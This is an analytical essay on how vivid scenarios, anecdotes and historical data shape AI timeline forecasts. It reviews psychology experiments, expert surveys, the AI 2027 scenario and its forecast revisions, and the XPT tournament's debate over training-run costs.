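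The forecaster in the example could most simply adjust her probabilities by dividing them all by 1.15, which lowers early arrival from 35% to 30%. That is still well above her original 20%, partly because she has split only early arrival into separate possibilities. If she also lists ways AGI could fail to arrive by 2035, such as a war, a ban, a shortage of money or a technical dead end, her total for late arrival may rise from 80% to 105%. Dividing by the new total of 140% lowers early arrival to 25%. A scenario about early AGI usually describes only early arrival in detail. To judge it fairly, a reader could write a few equally detailed stories in which AGI is late.

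### What multiplication leaves out

The 11% for the ten-step scenario is the probability of that exact chain of events, but AGI by 2035 could also happen in other ways. If there were five independent routes, each with an 11% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.89⁵, or about 44%. A reader can therefore think the detailed plot of *AI 2027* very unlikely and still expect AGI within a few years.

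The same reasoning applies to failure. Any of several unlikely mishaps can delay a construction project, and AI progress could likewise stall in many ways. Either side of the AI debate can therefore use this argument.

Multiplying can also give too low an answer for the chain itself, if a forecaster forgets that the steps depend on one another. Imagine that AI progress is equally likely to stay fast or to stall. A scenario has three steps, and each has a 90% chance if progress stays fast and a 10% chance if it stalls. Considered alone, each step has a 50% chance. Multiplying those gives 12.5%, but the correct answer is:

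0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

Once one step succeeds, that is strong evidence that progress is fast, which makes the other steps more likely. A forecaster should therefore estimate how likely each step is given that the earlier ones have happened, but it is hard to imagine having seen several surprising events and revise all other expectations to match.

Small errors in the probability of each step also compound. If ten steps each have a 98% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 82%. Someone who is reluctant to go above 90% for any step will get 35%. A critic can therefore make almost any future look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Adding convincing details can have the opposite effect.

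Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities. A story without new facts can still justify a higher forecast if it reveals a route to the outcome that the forecaster had neglected, but only by as much as that route adds to the outcome's total probability.

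A forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, with 17% for the routes she can name and 3% for routes she hasn't thought of. She then reads a scenario with a route that is new to her. If she gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving by that route and no other, her 3% allowance already covered it, and she can leave her forecast at 20%. If she gives it 6%, the allowance was too small, and she should raise her forecast. If she still keeps 2% for other unknown routes, her new forecast is 17% + 6% + 2% = 25%. A narrative can lower a forecast in the same way, by describing an obstacle the reader had overlooked.

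### What people remember the next day

Forecasters rarely answer a survey right after reading the evidence, so what they remember matters. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, measured how quickly stories and statistics lose their influence. Their 2022 working paper describes the main experiment, a two-day study completed by 985 people recruited online.

Each participant considered three imaginary products and estimated the chance that a randomly selected review of each was positive. Every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the right answer without further information was 50%. For one product, participants received a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they received a story, which gave one review's rating and described the reviewer's experience in several sentences. In one story,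 Justin found stale fish and a rude waiter at a sushi restaurant and decided never to return. Participants received no further information about the third product. They gave their estimates immediately and again the next day, and more accurate estimates improved their chance of winning $30.

The table shows how far the estimates moved from 50% in the direction of the evidence, in percentage points:

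| Type of information | Same day | Next day | Share of the effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 | 5.6 | 73% |
| Story | 18.3 | 12.3 | 32% |

On the first day, people used both kinds of evidence sensibly. Bayes' rule would have moved the average estimate by 22.0 points for the statistics and 18.7 for the stories, if we count only the rating in each story. A day later, the story had more than twice the influence of the statistic. Participants had received no new information, so the change came from memory. When they wrote down what they remembered, 61% correctly recalled having received a story and whether it was positive or negative, but only 27% did so for the statistic, and 7% remembered the exact figures.

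Graeber and colleagues attribute most of the difference to interference, in which similar memories compete. Review counts are easier to confuse with one another than a story about stale sushi is with other stories. Consistent with this explanation, the difference grew when participants had to keep track of more products. Participants also remembered statistics longer when they imagined a typical review while reading the numbers.

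If experts' memories work the same way, someone who reads about METR's doubling time and about one agent that finished a week's work overnight could weigh both properly that evening but remember mainly the agent a month later. There is reason to expect a smaller effect among experts, because participants typically spent about half a minute on an arbitrary figure about a product that didn't exist, while a researcher who uses doubling times at work has much more to connect them to and can look them up. LEAP's panelists also have baseline figures in front of them as they answer.

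### Stories that outlast a correction

A later experiment did not require participants to remember anything. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people recruited online to judge four imaginary companies. For each company, participants saw one analyst's positive or negative verdict, either alone or with a paragraph of explanation, such as praise for the company's leadership. There was a 50% chance that the analyst was describing a different company. Participants gave an estimate, learned whether the verdict applied, and then gave a second estimate.

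If the verdict was about another company, participants should have returned to 50%. Those who had seen only the verdict ended up 1.3 points away, in the direction of the verdict, while those who had also read or watched the explanation ended up 4.2 points away. A similar effect remained even when participants knew in advance that the verdict was irrelevant. When Musolff and colleagues replaced the enthusiastic or critical explanations with neutral ones, the stories no longer had a significant extra effect. This suggests that the effect came from the positive or negative tone rather than from the extra detail alone.

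About a third of the effect came from people who said the story hadn't influenced them. Participants were also more confident in their estimates after false stories, although those estimates were less accurate. An effect of three or four points is small, but the stories were short, generic paragraphs about unfamiliar companies. A more memorable claim about AI may have a larger lasting effect, even after it turns out to be wrong. For example, people whom Moltbook impressed may not have fully returned to their earlier views when they learned of the humans behind it.

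Neither experiment tested AI experts or involved predicting when something would happen. Musolff and colleagues also define "story" more narrowly than people usually do when they talk about AI scenarios. In their definition, stories are accounts of specific events, which people treat as data, and narratives are ways of organising data. An anecdote about an AI agent is therefore a story, while a scenario about 2030 is much closer to a narrative. Such a scenario could be as memorable as the sushi restaurant story, but these results don't show that it would be.

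### Readings about AI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to testing a scenario on AI experts. The survey covered 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, and roughly one in ten worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a short passage and rated the statements again. Field randomly assigned each person one of four readings:

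- an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, chosen as a vivid and emotional scenario about the near future
- a passage by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, about the difficulty of making AI pursue human goals
- an essay by Bill Joy warning about dangerous technologies, mostly other than AI
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention AGI or human extinction and served as a baseline

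After reading, people were slightly more concerned about the risks, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The vivid scenario and the WIRED article had similar effects. Field suggests that experts hold stable worldviews and may become defensive when someone challenges them.

A small sample could also explain the result. Only 87 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage if they were evenly divided. With so few people and a five-point scale, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. It would probably have detected a very large one, so we can at least doubt that a few pages of *Situational Awareness* greatly change the average machine-learning researcher's views.

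Prior familiarity is a less convincing explanation here because many participants didn't know the safety literature well. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. They may still have come across the general argument in the news.

The survey had no question about when AGI would arrive. The closest statement was "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed with it before the reading. Someone could disagree because she expects AGI soon or because she thinks even a distant danger deserves attention, so her expected date could change without changing her answer.

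Some participants explained what they disliked about their reading. One saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another complained that the writers "extrapolate naively from a graph" and argued that nobody can predict the future from trends. A third compared the passage to old forecasts that human-level AI would arrive once chips had as many transistors as the brain has neurons. Field doesn't say which passage each person had read, but the last comment seems to be about Aschenbrenner, whose argument combines trend lines with a story. Adding historical data to a narrative evidently gives some readers another reason to reject it.

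### Telling people a date

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three short texts about AI that could take over people's jobs. The texts differed only in the date they gave for this (2026, 2030 or 2060). According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the survey took place in March 2024, and each text described experts' predictions that machines could replace workers from software engineers to nurses. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, said how worried they were and rated several policies.

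The texts had little effect on when people expected the jobs to disappear, and earlier dates didn't generally make people more concerned than later ones. Readers in the three groups combined were more concerned about unemployment from technology than the control group was, but no more likely to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Of the three dates, only 2060 significantly increased worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more credible than a claim of imminent disruption.

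Anchoring was weaker than we might have expected. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, a random number moved estimates by 20 percentage points, while dates 34 years apart, which Menon and Zhang attributed to experts, barely moved expectations about jobs. People probably already had opinions about their own jobs, whereas few had any idea how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. They may also have dismissed dates that seemed absurd, such as a claim in March 2024 that machines would replace nurses by 2026.

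This evidence is about the general public, and about job losses instead of AGI. It also concerns a date given with only a short explanation. A longer narrative might have made 2026 seem more plausible by describing how it could happen.

Trying the technology doesn't necessarily alarm people either. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age adults in the UK use generative AI. Those who used it didn't feel more at risk, and they became more positive about the technology. Here too, the findings cover risk and attitudes, so they don't show whether people changed the dates they expected.

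### An evening at Harvard

The largest effect in these studies came from the least controlled one, which was based on a live event. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about the dangers of superhuman AI. He gave a 13-minute talk, discussed it for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after the event and could match the answers of 89.

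They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answers, but 29 raised them and 6 lowered them. The changes depended on how familiar people said they had been with the arguments:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
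|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started from similar estimates, so the newcomers didn't have more room to rise. We would expect this pattern if people update on new arguments and ignore familiar ones. It also fits Tversky and Kahneman's finding that a cause has the most influence when people wouldn't have thought of it themselves. But the fall among experts came from just two people, who had described themselves as experts and weren't necessarily AI researchers. Kestin and Soares call the evidence for a fall weak. They suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate Kestin's objections, for instance that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds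 of AI would have.

Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. Participants had just listened to a speaker who hoped to convince them, and some may have felt they should give a higher number, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the average would overstate the effect. Participants also chose between broad ranges, so someone who went from 59% to 61% counted as having moved by 20 points. The audience was also unusual, with an average of about 50% before the talk, compared with about 16% among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

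Even a real rise in perceived danger need not change anyone's timeline. Suppose a member of the audience gives superhuman AI an 80% chance of arriving this century and a 62.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, so her overall estimate of catastrophe is 50%. If the talk persuades her that such AI would be harder to control, she might raise the second figure to 71%. Her overall estimate would then be 57%, but she would still expect AI to arrive at the same time. In the studies about AI described here, only Menon and Zhang asked people when something would happen, and the answers barely changed.

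None of these studies directly compared narratives with historical data among timeline experts. Fossett's *Anticipating AI* (2026), a trial that four researchers registered in February 2026, might add relevant evidence. Its full title refers to beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning. The trial randomly assigns individuals to different conditions, but the researchers have kept the design secret so that participants don't learn it. The registry entry contains no results, and the researchers planned to finish the trial on September 30, 2026.

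Researchers who do compare the two in a trial should question participants at least twice. In the product experiment, the statistic had slightly more influence than the story on the first day but less than half as much as the story on the second, so questioning participants only on the first day would have led to the opposite conclusion.

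## AI 2027: a scenario with a forecasting model behind it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) combines a detailed story about AI with a mathematical model of the same events. Few forecasters have published both. The story follows AI from mid-2025 until it overtakes people at the end of 2027, and the accompanying research includes a forecast of when AI will automate coding. The team, called the AI Futures Project, has since revised its forecasts several times and graded the story against actual events, so we can follow how a few experienced forecasters used a narrative and historical data together.

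In the story, a fictional US company called OpenBrain focuses on building AI that can help with AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. A new model triples the pace in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal it the following month. By the end of the year, AI has gone from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at every task. In one ending the race to build more powerful AI continues, and in a more hopeful one the developers slow down.

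For 2025 and 2026, the writers mostly extended trend lines for computing, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, AI systems in the story speed up the research that improves them, so the later dates depend on how strong the writers thought that feedback would be. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times faster or slower.

### Choosing the year

When the team started work in 2024, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027. He has explained online that he based this on arguments about training AI agents on a larger scale and on a crude early version of one of the team's models. Further modelling and new evidence then moved his median to 2028. The team considered shifting the story by a year but decided that this would take a lot of time and wouldn't change its implications. Kokotajlo said they would have rewritten it if the modelling had convinced them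 that 2027 was implausible.

Eli Lifland, another of the writers, similarly said that the team wanted the scenario to express Kokotajlo's view instead of a compromise, and that the others found 2027 plausible enough to help. Lifland's own median was several years later. He said they hadn't explicitly chosen the year to attract attention, though he thought he had given some weight to warning people that things could get crazy very soon.

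Manuel, a forum user who reposted the scenario, recommended it as the best-researched report of its kind, but the research shaped the plot less than readers might assume. Kokotajlo recalled that the team wrote the story and the research papers in parallel, editing both for months. They copied the computing forecast directly into the story, and early research on AI goals largely determined the fictional systems' goals. The team used the timelines model mostly to check that 2027 was reasonable.

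### The most likely year and the median year

A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can be much earlier than her median year. Suppose she gives it a 6% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with smaller chances in each later year. Her most likely year is 2027, but she sees only a 26% chance of AGI by the end of that year. Her median year is 2029, when the cumulative chance passes 50%. This often happens with forecasts of new technology, because a project can finish decades late but not decades early.

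The way the team wrote the story also favoured early dates. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. Suppose a project has five stages, each with a 75% chance of taking four months and a 25% chance of taking a year. A writer who picks the most likely outcome at each stage will describe a project that takes 20 months. No other single sequence is more likely, but there is only a 24% chance that all five stages take four months. The most likely total is 28 months, because there is a 40% chance that exactly one stage takes a year. A story written step by step can therefore reach its ending before even the most likely date.

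The team disclosed the difference from the start, though not very prominently. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, co-writer Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and that other members expected later dates. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move at least that fast only about a fifth of the time. The same information was in a footnote on the scenario's site. In November 2025 the team added a note to the main page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians had been somewhat later.

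Many people still took 2027 as the team's median. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, wrote that in January 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. But his median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and in February 2026 he expected AI to automate coding in 2029 and reach superintelligence about a year later. The article appeared in October, after he had twice moved his forecast to an earlier date. Some forum readers made the opposite mistake and thought the scenario's timeline was earlier than even the team's most likely date.

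One reader argued that choosing the most likely year was somewhat disingenuous when the writers' medians were later, and that people would dismiss the project if the scenario's events didn't happen in 2027. Lifland thought the choice was fine as long as the year fell roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the team was open about it. That seems a fair standard for a story, but a title with a year in it will look like a prediction for that year.

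Lifland also said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true (overlooking this is the conjunction fallacy), but he thought it valuable to work through specific possibilities even when each was unlikely.

### Two ways to calculate a date

The original timelines research used two methods to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would exist. This is an AI system that can do the coding work of AI research as well as a company's best engineers, but faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers.

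The first method extrapolates METR's time horizon. A forecaster takes the current horizon at 80% success, estimates the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and chooses how quickly the horizon will grow. A computer then repeats the calculation many times, varying the uncertain inputs, to produce a distribution of dates.

The second method, called benchmarks and gaps, starts with RE-Bench, the set of day-long research tasks. A forecaster estimates when AI will match the best people on it, then lists the skills a real engineering job requires that the benchmark doesn't test, such as handling large codebases and working without quick feedback. She estimates how long AI developers will need to close each gap and adds up the times. If AI is speeding up research by then, the gaps close sooner. For example, gaps that would take 36 months at today's pace would take 18 if research went twice as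 fast.

Both methods combine measurements with judgement, but the second relies more on judgement because nobody has data on how long such gaps take to close. Lifland's version of the model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he put his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes and unknown problems.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of these models. The main target was the shape of the growth curve. In many of the simulations, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take:

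T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months

As n grows, this total approaches 10T and never exceeds it. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite within 50 months, however many doublings the milestone requires. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach about eight working years from two starting points:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant five-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
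|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 80 months | 41 months |
| 14 seconds | 22 | 110 months | 45 months |

Starting from a horizon 64 times shorter delays the milestone by two and a half years if every doubling takes the same time, but by only about four months if each doubling is faster than the last. titotal objected that this made the model almost insensitive to how capable AI currently was. A model that is supposed to extrapolate from METR's data should produce quite different forecasts if the latest measurement is off by a factor of 64.

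titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly when extended backwards, and that the team had given too little justification for choosing it. The team's argument was that the gap in skill between one-year and two-year tasks is probably smaller than the gap between one-minute and two-minute tasks, so later doublings should be easier. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would also have an infinite horizon, so the curve has to bend upwards at some point if such an AI is ever built. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts or that each doubling should be 10% shorter.

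Lifland disagreed with titotal about method, but he accepted some of the criticisms and promised several changes to the write-up. One error was in a graph the team had shared, whose curve didn't match the model's output. At the end of 2025 the team replaced the old models with a new one, the AI Futures Model. Their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), lists "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from the time horizon, and two of them are close to titotal's complaints. The first is that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate, which can lead to vastly different dates. The second is that it isn't clear that any finite horizon corresponds to automated coding.

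### Grading the story

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened. It estimated how fast each quantity was progressing relative to the scenario, and the overall pace was about 65% of the scenario's. Lifland and Kokotajlo later added that newer data suggested "more like 75%".

The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the story, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 in the story, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the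 mean pace was 75% and the median 84%, though they considered this a worse measure.

The grade for the time horizon forecast depends on what counts as the prediction. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model at the scenario's speed, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve on the published graph.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure came mainly from quantities only loosely related to useful capability, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's contribution to software research had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. This shortfall matters more than a missed valuation because the second half of the scenario depends on AI speeding up research. One of the graders replied that company revenue, which does reflect usefulness, had since exceeded the prediction. The 17% figure was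 low partly because the team had corrected the starting point after concluding that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had thought.

In the story, the rapid takeoff starts about 21 months after publication and ends about 32 months after it. At 65% of that speed, it would start after 32 months, in December 2027, and end after 49, in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and staff to slow down, so they adjusted these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation assumes that everything in the story except its speed is right, although those other parts have the least data behind them.

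### Later, then earlier

The team's forecasts moved later during 2025. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo forecast AGI in 2028. By the end of the year, he forecast late 2029 for a less demanding milestone, the automated coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland's median went from 2030 for the superhuman coder to early 2032 for the automated coder, which he considers slightly easier to reach. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding.

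Evidence that task horizons were doubling every four months instead of seven affected forecasters differently. One of the model's creators commented that Kokotajlo, who had given AGI a 50% chance by 2027, should lower that figure a little because he had expected even faster progress. The commenter had given it 20–25% and saw no reason to change that estimate, but thought anyone at 10% or less should probably raise theirs.

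In 2026 the automated-coder forecasts moved earlier again:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April revision. METR had improved its task set and measured new models, and the team now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

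A rough calculation can separate the effects of these two changes. The longest measured 80% horizon in April was 1.5 hours. Reaching three working years from there takes 12 doublings, so shortening each doubling from 5.5 months to four brings the date forward by about 18 months. Lowering the requirement to one working year brings it forward by another six months. About a quarter of the revision therefore came from Kokotajlo's impression of a single model, and the rest came from the trend. Even with both changes, constant four-month doublings would not reach a one-year horizon until autumn 2029, so Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median depended on progress speeding up, as the original model's dates had.

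In August the team added two more ways to date the automated coder. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates how many times faster AI makes software engineers. If AI makes engineers twice as fast, the speedup is 2, and the simple version assumes that the speedup minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months left = doubling time × log₂[(required speedup − 1) / (current speedup − 1)]

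Kokotajlo's estimates were a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speedup of 20. That gives 21 months, or May 2028. His final median was earlier because the full model also allows AI to accelerate further progress. The current speedup is hard to measure, however. A METR study found values of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4 in a survey. If we keep Kokotajlo's other two estimates, the date changes like this:

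| Current speedup | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | May 2029 |
| 2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | September 2027 |

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had supplied the inputs. The team concedes that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Team members' forecasts also still differed widely. Kokotajlo was 90% sure that an automated coder would exist by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070.

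By then the scenario itself had become a forecasting tool. The August update put real progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and at 75% the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier to account for this comparison between real data and an imagined trajectory he had helped create.

The August update also clarified that the team now forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts were unclear on this point, and some members had already been making that assumption. Some of the apparent change between updates could therefore come from a change in the question.

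### One report in November

The largest revision came less than three months later, after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They now all expected a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Lifland's median for this milestone had been about 2030.

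Kokotajlo's August model, the team's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. The team updated by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Filtering like this is a standard way to use new data, but it assumes that the model is sound and that an unlikely future came true. The model could instead be wrong, and the team discusses several ways it might be. METR's estimate could also be too high. METR gave a wide range for the speedup, and a low prior probability is a reason to favour the lower end. The new date doesn't depend only on the filtered model, though, since simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

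Other readers of the same report changed their views less. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Naam drew nearly the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's data on real research tasks, where progress between June and October 2026 was far slower than *AI 2027* implied. But he had little Anthropic data, and METR's report was about Anthropic, so both findings could be correct.

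The team's explanations suggest that data influenced their dates more than the story did. Kokotajlo moved his median to a later date while writing a vivid account of early AGI, and he attributed the change to modelling and new evidence. Subsequent revisions also mostly followed measurements. The story probably had more influence on which measurements seemed important. People who expect AI to automate AI research will pay close attention to a report that this has begun, while people who expect slow adoption may care more about productivity statistics.

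We can't test that explanation with one team. Its members worked together, read the same evidence and knew one another's forecasts, so they don't count as independent cases. Kokotajlo also already expected AGI to arrive early before he wrote the scenario, which may be why he wrote it. A group that had built the same models without writing a story might have revised its dates in the same way.

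## What debate between experts and superforecasters changed

From June to October 2022, the XPT forecasting tournament had 169 experts and superforecasters with very different views debate their forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They made forecasts first alone and then in teams, where they exchanged written arguments, revised their forecasts and summarised the reasoning behind the high and low answers. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so anyone with good evidence had a reason to share it.

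*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, experts and superforecasters had not materially changed each other's views on threats to humanity. How dangerous AI is and when it will arrive are different questions, so we have to look at the timeline answers separately.

### The timeline answers

The clearest timeline answers come from a survey at the end of the tournament, described in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, and the median expert gave it 25%. AGI here meant cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. For transformative AI, which in XPT meant explosive economic growth, the medians were the 3.75% and 16% mentioned earlier. After months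 of debate, the experts still thought AGI about twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and explosive growth about four times as likely. These answers don't measure how much either group's forecasts had changed during the tournament.

Forecasts from before and after the debate can be compared on one question, the chance of explosive growth by 2100, which participants estimated during the tournament and again in the final survey. Among the experts who completed the survey, the median fell from 16.9% to 10%, while the superforecasters' median rose from 2.75% to 3%. The gap halved, almost entirely because the experts' median fell.

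It would be rash to credit the debate with this, because the survey answers are inconsistent. The experts' median probability of explosive growth was 16% by 2070 but only 10% by 2100, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Unless different people answered the two questions, some of them contradicted themselves. Although medians from separate questions can often look inconsistent when no individual is, the median for 2100 would have been at least as high as the median for 2070 if every person had given the later date at least as high a probability.

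The wording of the AGI question also mattered. About 36% of the experts gave AGI by 2070 a chance of 50% or more, but about 61% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arrive by the end of 2072. For superforecasters, the figures were 26% and 38%. The two extra years can't explain these gaps. Asking experts whether they agreed with a statement, instead of asking for a probability, apparently raised the share who seemed to expect AGI within fifty years by about 25 percentage points. No one has shown that the debate had as large an effect on timelines.

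### What the largest training run would cost

The debate had a clearer effect on participants' forecasts of how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. These aren't timeline forecasts, but compute-based timeline models use such spending estimates as an input, and the 2024 question resolved soon enough to check the answers.

Experts' forecasts of the cost of the largest training run began well above the superforecasters' and fell after discussion, while the superforecasters' rose slightly. The final medians for 2024 were $60 million for experts and $35 million for superforecasters. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar calculates that the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply spending that doubles every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050.

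People who argued for low forecasts cited the recent plateau in the cost of the largest experiments at around $10 million. One team noted that to keep up with an earlier, steeper trend, the largest experiment of 2021 would have had to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. The same trend led to $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than any company's budget, so it could not continue, and recent costs suggested that it had already ended. Others mentioned a shortage of training data and spending cuts at Meta and Google, and some wondered whether researchers had spent so much earlier just to show off. People who argued for high forecasts said that AI would start to earn money, that rich competitors had every incentive to outspend one another, and that a government might launch something like the Manhattan Project.

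OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. Hadshar cites an estimate that the training cost about $50 million, and Epoch AI has since put it at $40 million. Both estimates are higher than the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024, so that forecast was probably already too low when the tournament closed.

The 2024 figure is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million that year on the final training runs of the models it released. That total covers several models, but if no run had cost more than the experts' median of $60 million, OpenAI would have needed at least nine runs. Staying within the superforecasters' median of $35 million would have taken at least fifteen. Epoch's cost estimates are about twice as high when it uses the price of renting chips as when it spreads out the cost of buying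 them. Even if we halve the $500 million, the experts' median would require at least five runs of nearly equal size. As another rough guide, if costs grew from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 at the rate Epoch measured, 2.6 times a year, they would reach about $210 million by the end of 2024. That is 3.5 times the experts' median and six times the superforecasters'.

The experts probably moved away from the right answer during the debate, and the superforecasters moved slightly towards it. The two groups ended up closer together, but that doesn't mean their forecasts became more accurate.

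### Did the record mislead them?

One question can't show that the flat trend in past costs persuaded the experts to abandon a better forecast. The teams' summaries list the arguments people made, but not which ones changed anyone's mind. An expert might have lowered her forecast because of the $10 million figure, or because she was deferring to people with better forecasting records. Also, only 14 to 19 experts answered the questions on computing, and only five to seven of them were AI specialists, so a few people could have shifted the median.

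The historical data also supported different forecasts. A well-known 2018 OpenAI analysis estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, and later work with more data suggested about six months. Ajeya Cotra, who expected fast growth, forecast a $1 billion run by 2025 and then became less confident of it in 2022. Forecasters who extended the flat stretch of the record were too low, but they would have been too high had they extended the steep trend. The low forecasters lacked the most recent data point because OpenAI hadn't said what GPT-4 cost.

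A neighbouring question offers a plainer case of history doing harm. Asked for the lowest future price of computing, some participants worked from old price data and, without realising it, predicted that the cheapest computing of the future would cost more than computing already did. On a third question the record pushed the other way. Having seen how quickly the computing needed for an image-recognition task had fallen, superforecasters expected it to keep halving every 1.6 years, faster than the two to three and a half years in Cotra's model. (Hers was for transformative AI, where she expected slower gains, so the two aren't strictly comparable.)

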